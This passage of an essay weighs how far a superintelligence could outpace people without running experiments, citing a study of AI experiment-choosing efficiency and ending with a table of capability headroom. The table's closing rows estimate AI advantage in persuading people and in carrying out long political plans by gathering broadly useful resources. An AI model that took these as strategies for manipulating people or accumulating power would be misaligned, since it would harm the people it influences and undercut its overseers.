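The first two statements are true, but the conclusion assumes that people already make good use of their data and choose their experiments well. Amodei thinks they often don't. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. Amodei estimates that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this importance could come at least ten times as often.

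The choice of experiments can greatly affect how long it takes to find an answer. Suppose exactly one of a million chemicals kills a certain microbe, and each test takes a week. Someone who tests the chemicals one at a time will need about 500,000 weeks on average. If the chemicals can be mixed without affecting each other, they can test half of the remaining candidates together each week and find the right one in 20 weeks.

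It is even possible to finish in one week. Give each chemical a number and write it as 20 binary digits. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Test all 20 mixtures at once, and the results spell out the number of the right chemical. But no amount of intelligence can do it with fewer than 20 yes-or-no tests in every case, or get the results before the microbes have had their week. (Knowing some chemistry in advance could reduce the number of tests, because that knowledge is also data.)

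*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI chooses experiments in its own field, using eight machine learning research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a separate AI did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the paper compared the AI with the best human attempt.

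The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed roughly 17 hours of experiments to match what an expert achieved in 40. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

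None of the 540 final AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The same was true of the human experts' submissions. But the best human researchers were better than the AI at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much the score varied by chance, and ignored improvements smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

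These results show AI choosing better experiments. A separate test in the same study comes closer to measuring whether AI could do without experiments. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. On a scale where 1 is the usual change from one experiment to the next, guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61. Repeated runs differ by chance, so the lowest possible error is at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by about 2030.

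Such predictions let a researcher skip experiments whose results are nearly certain. But the models had the results of at least two earlier experiments each time, so they weren't predicting from thought alone. Jaffe and Sherburn also made one model keep thinking while its experiments ran. That model became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range includes the possibility of no improvement.

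It is hard to know how far these findings apply to other sciences, because the problems were small, with quick experiments and a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI does best when someone can grade the work. However, four problems are too few to be sure, and the experts never had to work without the score.

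Biology is slower. If a drug's harmful effects take ten years to appear, choosing better experiments may not reveal them sooner unless an earlier sign predicts them, and someone has to gather the evidence that it does. AlphaFold saved an enormous amount of laboratory work, but only because it could learn from decades of earlier experiments. A superintelligence could probably skip many experiments that people now run, especially where existing data already contain the answer, but it would still need the ones that provide information nobody has collected. The falling-apple dispute shows how easily people can overestimate what a small amount of data contains.

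### Headroom by task

The table gives rough estimates of how much better than people a superintelligence could be at five tasks. A sound cipher is one that no attack can break much faster than trying every key. The last two rows are the least certain, because nobody has measured the best possible performance on either task.

| Task | What limits it most | Likely headroom | Ways around the limit |
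|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather far ahead | Small errors grow quickly, even with excellent measurements | Small: perhaps four to ten days beyond today's ten | Give better odds, or prepare for several outcomes |
| Breaking a sound cipher | The number of steps | Almost none | Steal the key or exploit faulty software |
| Designing proteins | Laboratory tests, and scarce data on how proteins behave in living things | Large | Choose proteins that are easy to predict, and test many at once |
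| Persuading people | Probably their existing beliefs and interests, more than the difficulty of modelling their brains | At least moderate, since AI already does better than expert persuaders | Offer people something they want |
| Carrying out a political plan over several years | Unforeseeable events and the actions of opponents | Small for a fixed plan, possibly large for one that the planner keeps revising | Gather resources that are useful in most futures, and correct mistakes early |
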